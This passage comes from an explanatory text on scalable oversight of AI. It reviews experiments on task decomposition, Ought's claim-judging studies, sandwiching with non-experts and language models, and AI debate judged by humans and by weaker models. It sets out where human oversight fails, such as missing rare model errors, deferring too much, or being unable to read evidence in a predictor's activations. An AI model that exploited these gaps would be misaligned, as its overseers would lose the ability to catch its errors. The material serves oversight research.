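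The players spread their effort more unevenly than the average suggests, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 people, and it failed partly because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when the previous person had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for primes.

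Goldhaber and Evans don't treat this as proof that splitting work fails. The players were inexperienced and may have improved with practice, and the experiment included no proper comparison with people working alone. The relay also differs from HCH, where people can ask several subquestions and receive finished answers. But the relay does show that dividing a problem adds work, because each new person must learn enough about it to be useful.

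Ought (2019) announced in a progress update that it had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. This is closer to oversight, where people must judge an answer the predictor has already produced.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge claims about film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, supported by smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw one step and said how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

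| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row covers two fewer claims because too few people judged every step of the arguments for those two. Splitting the argument helped the group reject false claims without rejecting everything. But the group still rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The researchers also chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible and few false ones. Under two other rules they tried, accuracy with the fullest arguments was 59% and 55%. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges disagreed widely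 about the same steps.

When every step must pass, a sound argument is much less likely to be accepted the longer it is. The fullest arguments had about four steps on average. If a group wrongly rejects each sound step 20% of the time, a sound four-step argument passes about 41% of the time, close to the 10 out of 24 that Ought observed. A sound 20-step argument would pass about 1% of the time at the same error rate. A deeper tree helps only if people are much more reliable at judging its smaller steps.

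The experts also could not convey some knowledge through short quotations. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and quotations from the review containing the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. A reader of the whole review could tell that the activists were immature adults, partly because one was a college graduate, but no short quotation contained all the scattered clues. A pattern spread over billions of parameters may be much harder to convey in small pieces than a film review of a few thousand characters.

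### Non-experts with AI help

Ought's judges had no AI assistants. Later experiments gave non-experts a language model and compared them with experts, who could supply the right answers. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability is meant to lie between the non-experts' and the experts'.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave people multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects and about long stories they didn't have time to read properly. The participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help, they did better than either they or the model did alone, which is the gain that amplification needs, but they remained below the estimated level of experts.

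The gain may depend on whether the person can still catch the model's mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate. On three of the four tests with an expert score, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

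This was a large improvement for the novices, but they would have failed as overseers because they gave worse answers with the model's help than the model gave alone. They must sometimes have rejected its right answers or failed to ask for them. People are more likely to make a stronger model's answers worse, because more of those answers are already right. Training people to use the models better might close the gap, and an overseer could also learn when to defer. But an overseer who defers whenever the model is usually right won't catch its rare errors.

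Both experiments needed an answer key, so they tested only facts that somebody already knew. Someone could score 100% and still know nothing about the thief if no question was about thieves and no expert could have answered one.

### People as judges of debates

In a debate, an opponent points out the model's mistakes to the judge. Early experiments with debate failed, but later ones have partly succeeded. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University showed people written arguments for two possible answers to hard reading comprehension questions. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, even when each side could reply to the other.

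A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues at the same university got a better result with longer exchanges. Two people who had read a story debated a question about it in front of a judge who hadn't. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and a weaker language model acting as judge went from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which supports the hope that truth gives a debater an advantage.

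Debate's advantage is less clear on other tasks. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with weaker language models as judges, on questions that included mathematics and programming. Debate did better than a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but gave mixed results when their only advantage was better reasoning. People also scored much lower in the 2026 test on little-known technology, though about half of them had started with a mistaken belief.

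Verified quotation may also explain much of the judges' success in the reading experiments. Debaters could quote the hidden story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. A debater could still choose a misleading passage but couldn't invent one, and the opponent could reply with another. In the vault example, debaters could quote the video in the same way, but the video doesn't show the theft. The evidence is in the predictor's activations. Software could confirm that a debater had copied those numbers correctly, but the judge would still need to know which of them represented the diamond.
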